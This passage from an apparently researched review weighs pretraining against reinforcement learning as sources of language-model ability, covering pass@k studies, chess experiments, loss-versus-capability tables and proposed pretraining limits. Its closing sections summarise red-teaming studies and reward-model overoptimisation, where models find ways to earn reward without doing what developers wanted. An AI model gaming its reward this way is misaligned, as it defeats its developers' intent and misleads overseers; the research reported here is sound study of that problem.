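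Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems that each model had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the tuned model to 23 of 25. On AIME the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Base models also caught up on programming tasks, where the code has to pass a set of tests and guessing almost never works. Lucky guesses probably inflate base models' scores on some mathematics tests, but they can't explain the whole pattern. Wen and colleagues also required the reasoning to be complete, which penalises a base model for skipping steps it could have written out.

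Another objection is that overall pass@256 can fall even when a model has learned to solve new problems, for example if it gains 10 and loses 30. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains why losses are likely. During training, the model commonly makes eight attempts at each problem. If it succeeds once in those eight, its success rate is probably high enough that it is already almost certain to succeed at least once in 256 attempts. More training on that problem can't improve pass@256, but it keeps shifting probability from rarer solutions to the ones the model already finds most often.

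The first experiment tracked the problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had failed in all 256 attempts before training. Some became solvable early in training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems were no longer solved. Chance could account for part of this, because a problem with a success rate of 0.5% goes unsolved in 256 attempts 28% of the time and may look newly solved in the next test. The second experiment is more convincing. Training used only problems where all eight attempts had failed, and pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's. Every one of those attempts earned a reward of −1, so the training could only make wrong answers less likely, which was apparently enough for some correct answers to appear.

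### Longer training and agent tasks

*ProRL* (2025), a study of prolonged reinforcement learning, gave a different reply to Yue and colleagues. According to Wen and colleagues, it argued that earlier experiments may have covered a single subject and stopped before the model had begun to explore. The study found new patterns of reasoning, but also some loss of performance when the model was allowed many attempts.

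More training on the same narrow set of problems seems to further reduce how many problems a model can solve when given many attempts. Chen, Zheng and colleagues found that between the 5th and 20th rounds of training on the same problems, pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Yue and colleagues also found that pass@256 fell with every extra stretch of training. If prolonged training does extend ability, it probably needs a wider range of problems.

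Most of this research used problems that a model answers in a single response, whereas an agent works in many steps, calling tools and reading what they return. In *KARL* (2026), Databricks AI Research trained GLM 4.5 Air, an already fine-tuned open model, to answer questions by repeatedly searching a collection of documents. One task was to write reports combining findings from biomedical abstracts. Because reports get partial credit for each expected fact, Databricks used max@k, the best score in k attempts, instead of pass@k. After three rounds of training, the model's best score in two attempts was higher than the starting model's best in 16.

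Another task was to identify something from several clues scattered across web pages. The starting model had failed some of the training questions in all 16 attempts, and Databricks left those out of the training. The trained model solved 37% of them at least once. It also solved, at least once, every question that the starting model had always solved.

Sixteen attempts are few for judging what a model cannot do. In the two-problem example, the tuned model is also well ahead at 16 attempts. A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts will fail all 16 attempts 72% of the time. The biomedical test had only 65 questions. *KARL* is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can improve agents at every number of attempts tested, but weaker evidence that the starting model lacked the skills altogether.

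Databricks also identified which skills had improved. During a long search, the agent has to summarise its own history to save space, so Databricks had one model search while another wrote the summaries. The next table gives accuracy on the task with clues.

| Model that searches | Summaries by the starting model | Summaries by the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Trained model | 0.46 | 0.57 |

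Most of the gain came from better summaries. If an agent's summary drops a vital clue halfway through a search, the agent is likely to fail however well it searches afterwards. Because the agent summarises many times during a task, improving that step can let it complete tasks it would otherwise fail.

### Chess as a model of the whole training process

The exact pretraining data of Qwen and GLM models is unknown, so it is hard to tell whether a solution was new to a model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by training models on chess instead of language. Each move is four tokens, which give the piece, the square it leaves, the square it reaches and any special feature such as check. The vocabulary has 81 tokens.

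The researchers trained chess models in the same stages as a language model. They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on games people had played on the website Lichess. Supervised fine-tuning then taught the models to write out several possible continuations before choosing one, so their reasoning consists entirely of chess moves. For reinforcement learning, the researchers used puzzles with a single correct line of play and rewarded a model only if it found every move. They excluded from the pretraining data any game containing a position used in the later training or the tests.

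They ran reinforcement learning on 36 combinations of model size and amount of pretraining, using four sizes from 20 million to 680 million parameters. One formula describes the results:

R = f(L) + g(N, D) × (log₁₀ C − 20)

R is the share of moderately hard puzzles that a model solves in one attempt, and C is the number of arithmetic operations used for reinforcement learning. L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of pretraining tokens. The function f gives R when C is 10^20, and g gives how many points R gains with each tenfold increase in C.

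For example, suppose f is 40% and g is 8 points for a well-pretrained model, while f is 30% and g is 5 points for a poorly pretrained one. They score 32% and 25% after 10^19 operations, and 40% and 30% after 10^20, so the gap that pretraining created grows from 7 points to 10 with more reinforcement learning.

In the experiments, models with a lower pretraining loss almost always scored higher after reinforcement learning. The strength of the rank correlation was 0.93 with the least reinforcement learning and 0.99 with the most, where 1 is a perfect match. The loss predicted scores after heavy reinforcement learning better than scores before any. The rate of improvement, g, depended mainly on how much text the model had seen in pretraining and less on its size. In chess at least, pretraining determines both how well a model performs after reinforcement learning and how quickly it improves.

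The formula is reliable only within limits, because it is a straight line fitted to the early part of a curve. The curve must eventually level off, since no model can solve more than 100% of the puzzles.

Shen and colleagues also looked for the best way to divide a fixed computing budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones. Reinforcement learning helps a weakly pretrained model too little to be worth starting early, but once pretraining brings diminishing returns, more of the budget should go to reinforcement learning. When they used the formula to search over many possible budgets, the best share rose with model size, from about 20% at 50 million parameters to 28% at 680 million.

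The results above are for single attempts. With 16 attempts (pass@16), the smallest model improved sharply at the start of reinforcement learning, but the larger models' scores stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell. Extra pretraining often raised pass@16 more than the same amount of computation on reinforcement learning, which is consistent with Yue and colleagues' findings.

A flat score could mean that nothing changed or that gains and losses cancelled out. Researchers can check this in chess because each position has a short list of legal moves. Shen and colleagues estimated the probability of every legal move before and after reinforcement learning, averaging over 128 samples of the model's reasoning. On easy puzzles, training mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it more often brought a correct move from below 5% into the model's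 top three, but it also more often raised the probability of a wrong move that the model already favoured. Sharpening all the probabilities by the same amount explained the changes only moderately well.

A move with a probability just under 5%, say 4%, would still appear at least once in 16 attempts about half the time. If a puzzle needs three such moves in a row, the chance of finding them all in a single attempt is about 1 in 16,000. As with the 20-step solution discussed earlier, making each step more likely can make the full solution likely enough to find. Training taught the models to consider more alternatives but not to look further ahead, and they still had trouble with continuations of more than five moves.

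Shen and colleagues tested whether the pattern extends to language by pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. They saved 14 versions along the way and gave each the same supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Again, a lower pretraining loss predicted a higher score after reinforcement learning, and versions trained on more text improved faster. This supports the finding about pretraining data. The experiment doesn't show what model size contributes, because only the amount of text varied, or whether any solutions were new, because it measured only success on single attempts.

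### When reinforcement learning extends ability

Task difficulty explains part of the disagreement. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained 100-million-parameter models on computer-generated arithmetic stories, such as counting the animals in a zoo, that took between 2 and 10 operations to solve. An attempt counted as correct only if every step was right, so a lucky guess at the final answer did not count.

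On new stories of the same length, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, which was already close to its maximum. On longer stories, pass@128 rose by up to 42 points, but only when the base model could occasionally solve the training problems, which needed 11 to 14 operations. The gains disappeared when the training problems were much easier or much harder.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues changed the setting of the stories while keeping the arithmetic the same. When the new setting was absent from the pretraining data or made up only 0.1% of it, reinforcement learning failed to carry the model's skills over to that setting. At 1% it succeeded, even on stories with 20 operations, although all the pretraining examples in that setting had just two. Pretraining had to supply a starting point, consistent with the common summary, but reinforcement learning built far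 more on it than that summary implies.

Their account fits some of Yue and colleagues' results better than others. On one of the mathematics tests, the base model already solved 96% of the problems within 256 attempts, so there was little left to gain. It solved only 69% of the competition problems, yet reinforcement learning did not raise that share. Perhaps too few of the training problems for that test were at the edge of the model's ability, but Yue and colleagues did not select problems on that basis, so their experiment can't confirm this.

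The order of training may also matter. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, saved copies of a 1-billion-parameter model during pretraining and applied reinforcement learning directly to each. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, this raised the score on school mathematics from about 2% to 18%, excluding some runs from such early copies that failed to improve. Direct reinforcement learning increased both pass@1 and pass@32, whereas reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning increased pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32.

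Bansal and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning causes the narrowing. That can't be the full explanation, because Yue and colleagues found narrowing in mathematics even when they applied reinforcement learning directly to base models. The two studies' results may differ because Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, or because their small model had more left to learn.

On competition mathematics, the same study found that adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical and reasoning text to the pretraining data made the gain from reinforcement learning much larger. Enlarging the model to 4 billion parameters raised its scores before and after reinforcement learning but left the gain about the same. This agrees with the chess experiments, where the amount of pretraining text affected the rate of improvement more than model size did.

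*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) argues that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the starting model can already do. If the model sometimes produces complete solutions, training makes them more frequent. If it has the individual skills but can't combine them, training can help only if the model produces the right combination at least occasionally. If it lacks a necessary skill, it probably needs other training first.

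Qu tested this on strings of five digits with two operations. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applying them in that order turns 48213 into 82134 and then 12134. Three small models learned each operation separately until they were nearly perfect. Qu gave some copies 100 or 300 examples that combined the operations, then trained every copy with reinforcement learning on problems that needed two to four operations. The table gives scores before and after reinforcement learning.

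| Model | Combined examples | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 100 | 6% → 45% | 18% → 48% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 300 | 75% → 99% | 89% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 100 | 5% → 31% | 7% → 32% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 300 | 19% → 87% | 53% → 97% |
| Gemma 3, 1B | 0 | 0% → 48% | 0% → 50% |
| Gemma 3, 1B | 100 | 55% → 98% | 63% → 99% |
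| Gemma 3, 1B | 300 | 96% → 99% | 99% → 100% |

Knowing both operations was not enough for either Qwen model to solve combinations of them. After a hundred examples of combinations, each model had a few successes. Reinforcement learning then raised both pass@1 and pass@64, so it did more than make the models reliable on problems they could already solve within 64 attempts.

Gemma could solve the combinations before reinforcement learning, but very rarely. Qu found that it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each, which could mean as few as 6 successes in 128,000 attempts. Reinforcement learning built on these successes and raised Gemma's score to 48%. A researcher who had seen only the test problems would have concluded that the ability was entirely new.

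The experiment supports the idea that a model must be able to succeed sometimes for reinforcement learning to work, but gives less support to the idea that measuring individual skills is useful. Copies that had learned only the first operation, and then 300 combinations, improved greatly with reinforcement learning even though they still failed at the second operation alone. Qu acknowledges that testing skills separately has not yet added anything to predictions based on whole solutions.

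### From small models to the largest systems

A model of any size probably has to succeed occasionally for reinforcement learning to help, because training can reinforce only answers that the model produces. The specific figures are much less likely to hold in other settings. The 1% threshold comes from arithmetic stories, and the 32% share of computation comes from a chess model with 20 million parameters. The chess task required no knowledge of the world and had only one right answer.

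A larger model probably succeeds occasionally on more problems, which would give reinforcement learning more to build on. In *Ring-Zero*, the closest test at a realistic size, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter base model on mathematics without any human-written solutions. They describe an early phase of "discovery", which widened the range of problems the model could solve, then a longer phase of "sharpening", in which the model improved within that range. The trillion-parameter model also learned from fewer attempts than one with 104 billion parameters and reached a higher final score.

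This is hard to reconcile with the idea that reinforcement learning only narrows what a model can do. It doesn't show that the early solutions were wholly new, and Tang and colleagues describe the early phase as unlocking dormant abilities. They designed their algorithm to keep learning from improbable tokens that standard methods ignore when an update would change their probabilities too much, so other methods may give a different result.

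Yue and colleagues tested models of at most 32 billion parameters, mostly after training on a narrow range of problems, so their results can't establish a limit on what reinforcement learning can add to the largest systems. A comparable test of those systems would be difficult because outsiders usually have no access to the base models behind commercial products, and a thousand attempts at a task that takes an agent several hours would be very expensive even for the developer. Most of the public evidence about the largest systems therefore comes from the scores of finished models.

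## The record of released models: pretraining loss against finished ability

Until late 2026, outsiders could test the largest laboratories' finished models but knew almost nothing about the base models behind them. On 22 November, Pachocki published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's base models back to GPT-3.5. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author on the 2020 scaling study, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's loss curve. These figures let anyone check how closely the abilities of released models have followed the loss of their base models.

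### Loss and ability in seven models

OpenAI measures loss on code from its own codebase, which it keeps out of training. The losses are low because code is fairly predictable. A loss of 0.904 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.5. Anthropic likewise uses its own code, so only the slopes of the two companies' curves are comparable.

Kaplan compared the losses with an internal Anthropic index of ability. Its scores are close to those of the public index described in Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. The public index gives more weight to the benchmarks that best distinguish between models. Its scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but in theory a gain of 10 points means the same anywhere on it. When the index began, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly doubling the length of tasks that models could complete.

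The next table combines Kaplan's figures with Epoch AI's scores for the same models. Kaplan's figures are as reported in a Japanese news summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). "Claude 3.6 Sonnet" is the usual nickname for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Finished model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
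| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Claude models | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 | 141.8 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but ranked third on Anthropic's index. It scored 10 points more than GPT-4o, while o1 scored 15.5 more with no visible change in loss, and o3 scored 22 more. OpenAI trained o1 and o3, unlike the other two, to reason at length before answering, using large-scale reinforcement learning. Kaplan concludes that this kind of training greatly improved ability but barely changed loss.

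The pattern also holds over a longer period. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between the losses of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, but Epoch AI scores GPT-4 at 126.2 and GPT-5.2 at 153.3. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also have similar losses, but their scores are 21 points apart. Mowshowitz infers that, apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply larger, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from fine-tuning and the shift to reasoning models.

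### Why the table is not a clean split

These comparisons are evidence against the simplest form of the common summary, but they don't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. Part of the gain comes from extra computation at the time of use, because o1 and o3 write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer and GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 do not. Reinforcement learning trained o1 and o3 to use that computation well, so the effects of fine-tuning and extra computation are hard to separate.

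Open models can be examined more closely because their developers say which base model each was built on. DeepSeek built the four models below on the same base model. The scores are from Epoch AI.

| Model | Released | Reasons at length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | No | 133.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Yes | 139.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3, updated | March 2025 | No | 137.1 |
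| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | Yes | 142.0 |

The reasoning models lead their ordinary counterparts by 6.6 and 4.9 points. The updates, which changed the fine-tuning, added 4.0 points to the ordinary model and 2.3 to the reasoning model. Epoch AI's margins of error are up to 7 points wide, so the gains from the updates may be partly noise, but the gaps between reasoning and ordinary models are too large for noise to explain. Fine-tuning therefore raised the score of a fixed base model by about 9 points in five months, and probably more than half of that gain depended on the longer answers.

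OpenAI's models may also differ in ways that the loss does not measure. The small difference between o1 and o3 suggests that their base models were not identical. A laboratory could add mathematical text to the pretraining data with almost no change in the loss on its own code. In the EvoLM experiments, such text mattered more than any later stage of training. Some of the ability that seems, from the table, to come from reinforcement learning could instead have come from changes like this.

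The table also lacks a model with GPT-4.5's base and o3's training. If size and fine-tuning interact, GPT-4.5's base might have gained more from reinforcement learning than GPT-4o's did. GPT-5.5 comes closest to that model. Its loss is similar to GPT-4.5's and it scores 158.7, but OpenAI released it a year after o3 and had developed its fine-tuning further by then.

### The case for pretraining

Pachocki instead concludes from the same history that pretraining creates the intelligence that later methods put to use. The argument starts from the equivalence of prediction and compression. A model that gives the next token a probability p can store that token in −log₂ p bits, so better prediction means smaller files. To compress code further, a model has to find regularities it had missed. It learns the easy ones, such as spelling and punctuation, early. After that, predicting the next line may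 require working out what the code does.

The first and fourth rows below show two of the losses that OpenAI links to abilities, as given in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The last row is Pachocki's forecast.

| Loss | Perplexity | Bits per token | Models or abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 1.43 | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.904 | 2.47 | 1.30 | GPT-4o and o1 |
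| 0.876 | 2.40 | 1.26 | GPT-4.5 |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 1.10 | Models begin to resolve open mathematical problems |
| 0.70 to 0.68 | 2.01 to 1.97 | 1.01 to 0.98 | Further "transformative capabilities" |

Pachocki does not know what those further capabilities will be. When the graph came out, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which ability would appear at which loss. The links between loss and ability were observed afterwards, in models that also had more reinforcement learning than their predecessors, so they can't show that a loss of 0.76 made the mathematics possible.

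Still, the view has support from the chess experiments, where models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after reinforcement learning, and models pretrained on more text improved faster. If large language models behave the same way, the results in mathematics may have required a better base model, even though reinforcement learning produced the visible gains. OpenAI's record from 2023 to 2025 shows that ability can rise a long way while pretraining loss stays the same, but it doesn't show how much further ability could have risen on the same base model.

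### The acceleration of 2026

The loss later began to fall much faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's 13 published models for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They fitted two straight lines to the losses and estimated from the data where the lines should meet. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the older rate and less than five months at the newer one.

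Only a few of the 13 models came out after the break, so the steep line is based on little data. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly an artefact, because recent models train on more code and a test made of code would exaggerate their general progress. OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out sample is small. It also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may distort comparisons between models with different tokenizers. Mowshowitz doubts that the acceleration is an artefact. Ivanov offers some evidence on Ord's point about code. Among open models, losses on code, web text and miscellaneous documents correlate strongly.

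If pretraining loss determines finished ability, a sevenfold acceleration in the fall of loss should also show up in ability. Epoch AI's scores for OpenAI's main models rose from 147.1 for o3 in April 2025 to 153.3 for GPT-5.2 in December, a rate of about 9.5 points a year, and then to 161.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, about 13.5 points a year. Progress sped up by about 40%, far less than sevenfold. But this is a weak test, because GPT-5.5 still had about the same loss as GPT-4.5 in April 2026, so the period from December to July includes only the beginning of the steep fall. The GPT-6 models, which came later, would make a better test.

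### Progress at a fixed loss

With only a few models from each company, it is hard to say how much of the progress in ability the loss explains. Ivanov's regression, the source of the 52% figure in the introduction, uses more of them. It covers 19 open reasoning models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on text published after all the models' training data ended, corrected it for differences in tokenizers, and fitted the formula

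score = a + b × loss + c × release date.

The coefficient c is the number of index points that models with equal loss gained per year. Its estimated value was 6.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0, and the formula explained 90% of the variation in scores. Over the same period the best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so c was 52% of their rate of improvement.

The calculation assumes that loss and release date have separate, linear effects, so that a year of progress in fine-tuning adds 6.9 points for small and very large models alike. The experiments that varied both factors give reasons to doubt this. The calculation also uses release date to represent everything that changed apart from the loss, including any tuning for the benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open models tune for benchmarks more aggressively than other developers do.

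The estimate also depends on the divisor. The method Ivanov used to calculate it puts the overall frontier, including closed models, at 16.6 points a year, and dividing 6.9 by that figure would give 42%. Restricting the data to one laboratory changed the estimate more than other checks did, though 52% stayed within the margins of error. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models.

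If the figure is right, the remaining 48% is the part of progress that came with a falling loss. Not all of it is due to size, because laboratories also lower the loss with better data and training methods. Patel and Han's experiments with small models suggest that data may contribute the most of the three.

### How much reinforcement learning can teach

Reinforcement learning might be an inefficient way for a model to gain ability. Ord argues this in Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) by counting how much information a model gets from each kind of training.

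In pretraining, a model learns from every token. Picking one token out of 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information. Once the model knows how common each token is, the next token provides about 11 bits, and late in training, when the model can guess most tokens from the context, it provides about 3. In reinforcement learning on pass-or-fail tasks, the model may write thousands of tokens and then learn only whether it succeeded. That result provides at most 1 bit, when the model succeeds half the time, and an average of 0.08 bits when it succeeds in 1% of attempts.

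| Training | Tokens per lesson | Most it can learn | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, late stage | 1 | about 3 bits | 3 |
| Reinforcement learning on a competition problem | 10,000 | 1 bit | 0.0001 |
| Reinforcement learning on a long agent task | 1,000,000 | 1 bit | 0.000001 |

Ord estimates the disadvantage at between a thousandfold and a millionfold, growing as tasks get longer. To check the figure of 3 bits per token, Ord divides GPT-4's storage by its training data, assuming about a trillion parameters and ten trillion tokens. This overstates the information gained from pretraining because it counts some 30 bits for each parameter. In the experiments on invented biographies, models stored only about 2 bits of facts per parameter, which would come to 0.2 bits per token of GPT-4's data. At that rate, pretraining would still be ahead by a factor of 2,000 on the competition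 problem.

Ord raises several objections to the argument. The figures are upper limits, and a model may learn less in either kind of training. Developers can give credit for partial success, which carries more information than a pass or a fail. Bits also differ in value, since whether a solution worked is nearly always worth knowing, while much of pretraining goes into predicting the exact wording of unimportant internet comments.

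The last objection seems to be the most important, since a little information can have a large effect on a model that already knows a lot. If a laboratory trains a model on 10 million attempts, the results of those attempts carry at most 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. This is negligible beside the contents of a large base model, but it is eight times the size of the 151-kilobyte program with which Vergara-Browne and colleagues got nearly the best mathematics scores they could from a base model. Reinforcement learning can therefore be a poor source of facts and still raise test scores by 15 points. On this reading, Ord's figures support the part of the common summary that concerns knowledge. They are weaker evidence about ability, because a model may need very few bits to learn to combine skills it already has.

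Ord expects pretraining and reinforcement learning to differ in the breadth of the abilities they produce. Pretraining teaches a model even about subjects nobody planned to test, such as fashion and the Ming dynasty, so progress on one subject used to come with progress on many others. Reinforcement learning concentrates its gains in the chosen tasks. DeepMind's Go program, for example, was superhuman at Go but could not play noughts and crosses. Ord therefore predicted fewer surprising new abilities as laboratories shifted towards reinforcement learning. Pachocki agrees about the source of such surprises, writing that they emerge mainly through "progress on compression". But Ord was writing in October 2025, when pretraining had progressed little since GPT-4, and the steep fall in loss began four months later.

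### Fine-tuning measured as extra pretraining

An older proposal converts gains from fine-tuning into pretraining computation instead of counting bits. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defines the compute-equivalent gain as the factor by which a developer would have to multiply the training computation to get the same improvement in a benchmark score. Most of the techniques it surveyed, which included prompting methods and tools as well as fine-tuning, had a compute-equivalent gain of more than five. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

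The gains of OpenAI's reasoning models can be roughly expressed as equivalent increases in pretraining. According to Ord, GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much pretraining as GPT-4, and it scored 11.4 points higher on Epoch AI's index. If every tenfold increase adds 11.4 points, o1's lead of 13.9 points over GPT-4o is equivalent to about 16 times as much pretraining, and o3's lead of 18.3 points to about 40 times. The true factors may be higher, since better fine-tuning probably accounts for some of GPT-4.5's gain.

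The amount of extra pretraining that fine-tuning is worth depends heavily on the test. Judged by people's preferences, InstructGPT's fine-tuning was worth more than a hundredfold increase in model size, but it was worth less on standard tests. The comparison also fails where no realistic amount of extra pretraining would match the result of fine-tuning, which may be the case for the hardest reasoning tasks. It was easier to make in 2023, when fine-tuning took little compute compared with pretraining.

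### Limits based on pretraining loss

Pachocki proposed that laboratories agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models. Such a limit would restrain ability only to the extent that ability depends on pretraining, and if Ivanov's estimate applies to the leading laboratories, it could at most halve the speed of progress. Kaplan warns that laboratories would turn to more reinforcement learning instead, which may be more dangerous. *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) raises the same worry, along with concern about cheating. A laboratory could make its loss look worse without weakening its model. For example, a model that never wrote the letter Z would have an infinite loss on ordinary text but might still be very capable. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits"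 for training, but*, adds that Anthropic's models split words into more tokens, which lowers their loss per token, though OpenAI staff replied that this is easy to correct. Kaplan, however, considers loss a far better measure of ability than training computation, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support a limit despite its gaps. They argue that it would buy time, that auditors would probably notice blatant cheating, and that laboratories could extend the agreement to fine-tuning later. They would favour it much more if it also restricted the build-up of unused improvements in training methods, because ability could otherwise jump once someone relaxed or broke the limit. They also think that today's base models may already be good enough for fine-tuning alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human, so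 a lasting slowdown would need other limits too.

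## Experiments on how well fine-tuning controls behaviour as models grow

The experiments suggest that fine-tuning has a stronger effect on larger models but does not reliably shape their behaviour more precisely. The common summary attributes behaviour to fine-tuning, which implies that fine-tuning should control a large model at least as well as a small one. A larger model learns more from each training example, which should help. But it may also learn unintended lessons from those examples, or find better ways to earn a reward without doing what the developers wanted.

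### Early evidence that larger models respond better

The first evidence came from Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The researchers applied RLHF to models of up to 52 billion parameters, rewarding helpful answers and polite refusals of harmful requests. They averaged each model's accuracy over seven standard tests. Without solved examples in the prompt, RLHF lowered the scores of small models but raised those of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models. With solved examples, the two large models scored about the same before and after RLHF.

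RLHF seems to have drawn out abilities the large models already had, since a few examples in the prompt helped them as much. The loss in small models is harder to explain. Bai and colleagues point to earlier findings that larger models forget less of what they know when they are trained on something new. RLHF also made large models more truthful on TruthfulQA, and the gain grew with size, as it did in OpenAI's InstructGPT experiment.

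OpenAI saw an alignment tax even at 175 billion parameters, so size can't be the only factor. OpenAI's reward model had only 6 billion parameters, while Anthropic trained larger ones, and the two training procedures also differed in other ways. RLHF barely changed GPT-4's average exam score, which fits Anthropic's result better.

A second Anthropic study tested behaviour directly. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had 324 crowdworkers hold nearly 39,000 conversations in which they tried to make a model produce something harmful or offensive. The models had 2.7, 13 or 52 billion parameters, and each size came in four versions:

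- a base model with one example conversation in its prompt
- the same model with 14 examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant
- a version that wrote 16 answers and showed the worker the two that a reward model rated least harmful
- a version with RLHF.

After each conversation, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4, and the reward model scored the most harmful answer. The reward model's scores indicated that larger RLHF models were harder to provoke into harmful answers, but showed no trend with size for the other versions. The workers' ratings showed no clear trend with size for any version.

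RLHF had trained the models to raise the reward model's scores, so those scores overstate how well RLHF works. The workers' ratings don't have this bias, but they are noisy. When reviewers rated 1,000 of the conversations again, agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This noise could hide a real trend, though probably not a very large one.

The reward model grew along with the language model, so the largest language model was trained with the best reward model. The trend may therefore be due to better reward models rather than to larger language models responding better to training. The version that chose among 16 answers provides some evidence against this explanation. It was hard to provoke into harmful answers at every size, so even the smallest reward model could apparently identify a harmless answer. But its answers were often harmless because they were evasive,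 and evasive answers are easy to identify.

More recent work suggests that reinforcement learning may not be the most important stage for safe behaviour. Google DeepMind's interpretability team took a Gemini model that had only been pretrained and gave it the usual supervised fine-tuning. Most of the safety-related properties of finished Gemini models seemed to come from these two stages together. The result surprised the team, and they do not claim that it holds for other companies' models.

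### Optimising an imperfect reward

RLHF trains a language model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly, but the reward model only approximates human judgement. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect of optimising too heavily against a reward model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements of every answer would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Then they optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each of the smaller reward models, whose scores are called the proxy reward.

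As training continued, the proxy reward kept rising, but the true reward rose to a peak and then fell. Gao and colleagues call this over-optimisation. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are usually better, and training would then produce answers far longer than anyone wants.

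Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model. Two formulas fitted the true reward R, measured from a starting value of zero:

Best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it later. For reinforcement learning, the true reward peaks where d equals e^(α/β − 1).

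In the reinforcement learning runs, α was nearly the same for every reward model, while β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. The next table uses invented constants to show the effect of a smaller β. α is 1 in both columns, and β is 0.5 for the small reward model and 0.4 for the large one.

| KL divergence from the start | True reward, small reward model | True reward, large reward model |
|---|---|---|
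| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.31 | 1.45 |
| 9 | 1.35 | 1.68 |
| 16 | 1.23 | 1.78 |
| 36 | 0.62 | 1.70 |
| 64 | −0.32 | 1.35 |

With the small reward model, the answers start getting worse at a divergence of about 7, and by 64 they are worse than before training. With the large one, they improve until about 20. A modest fall in β therefore lets developers train much longer before the answers start getting worse.

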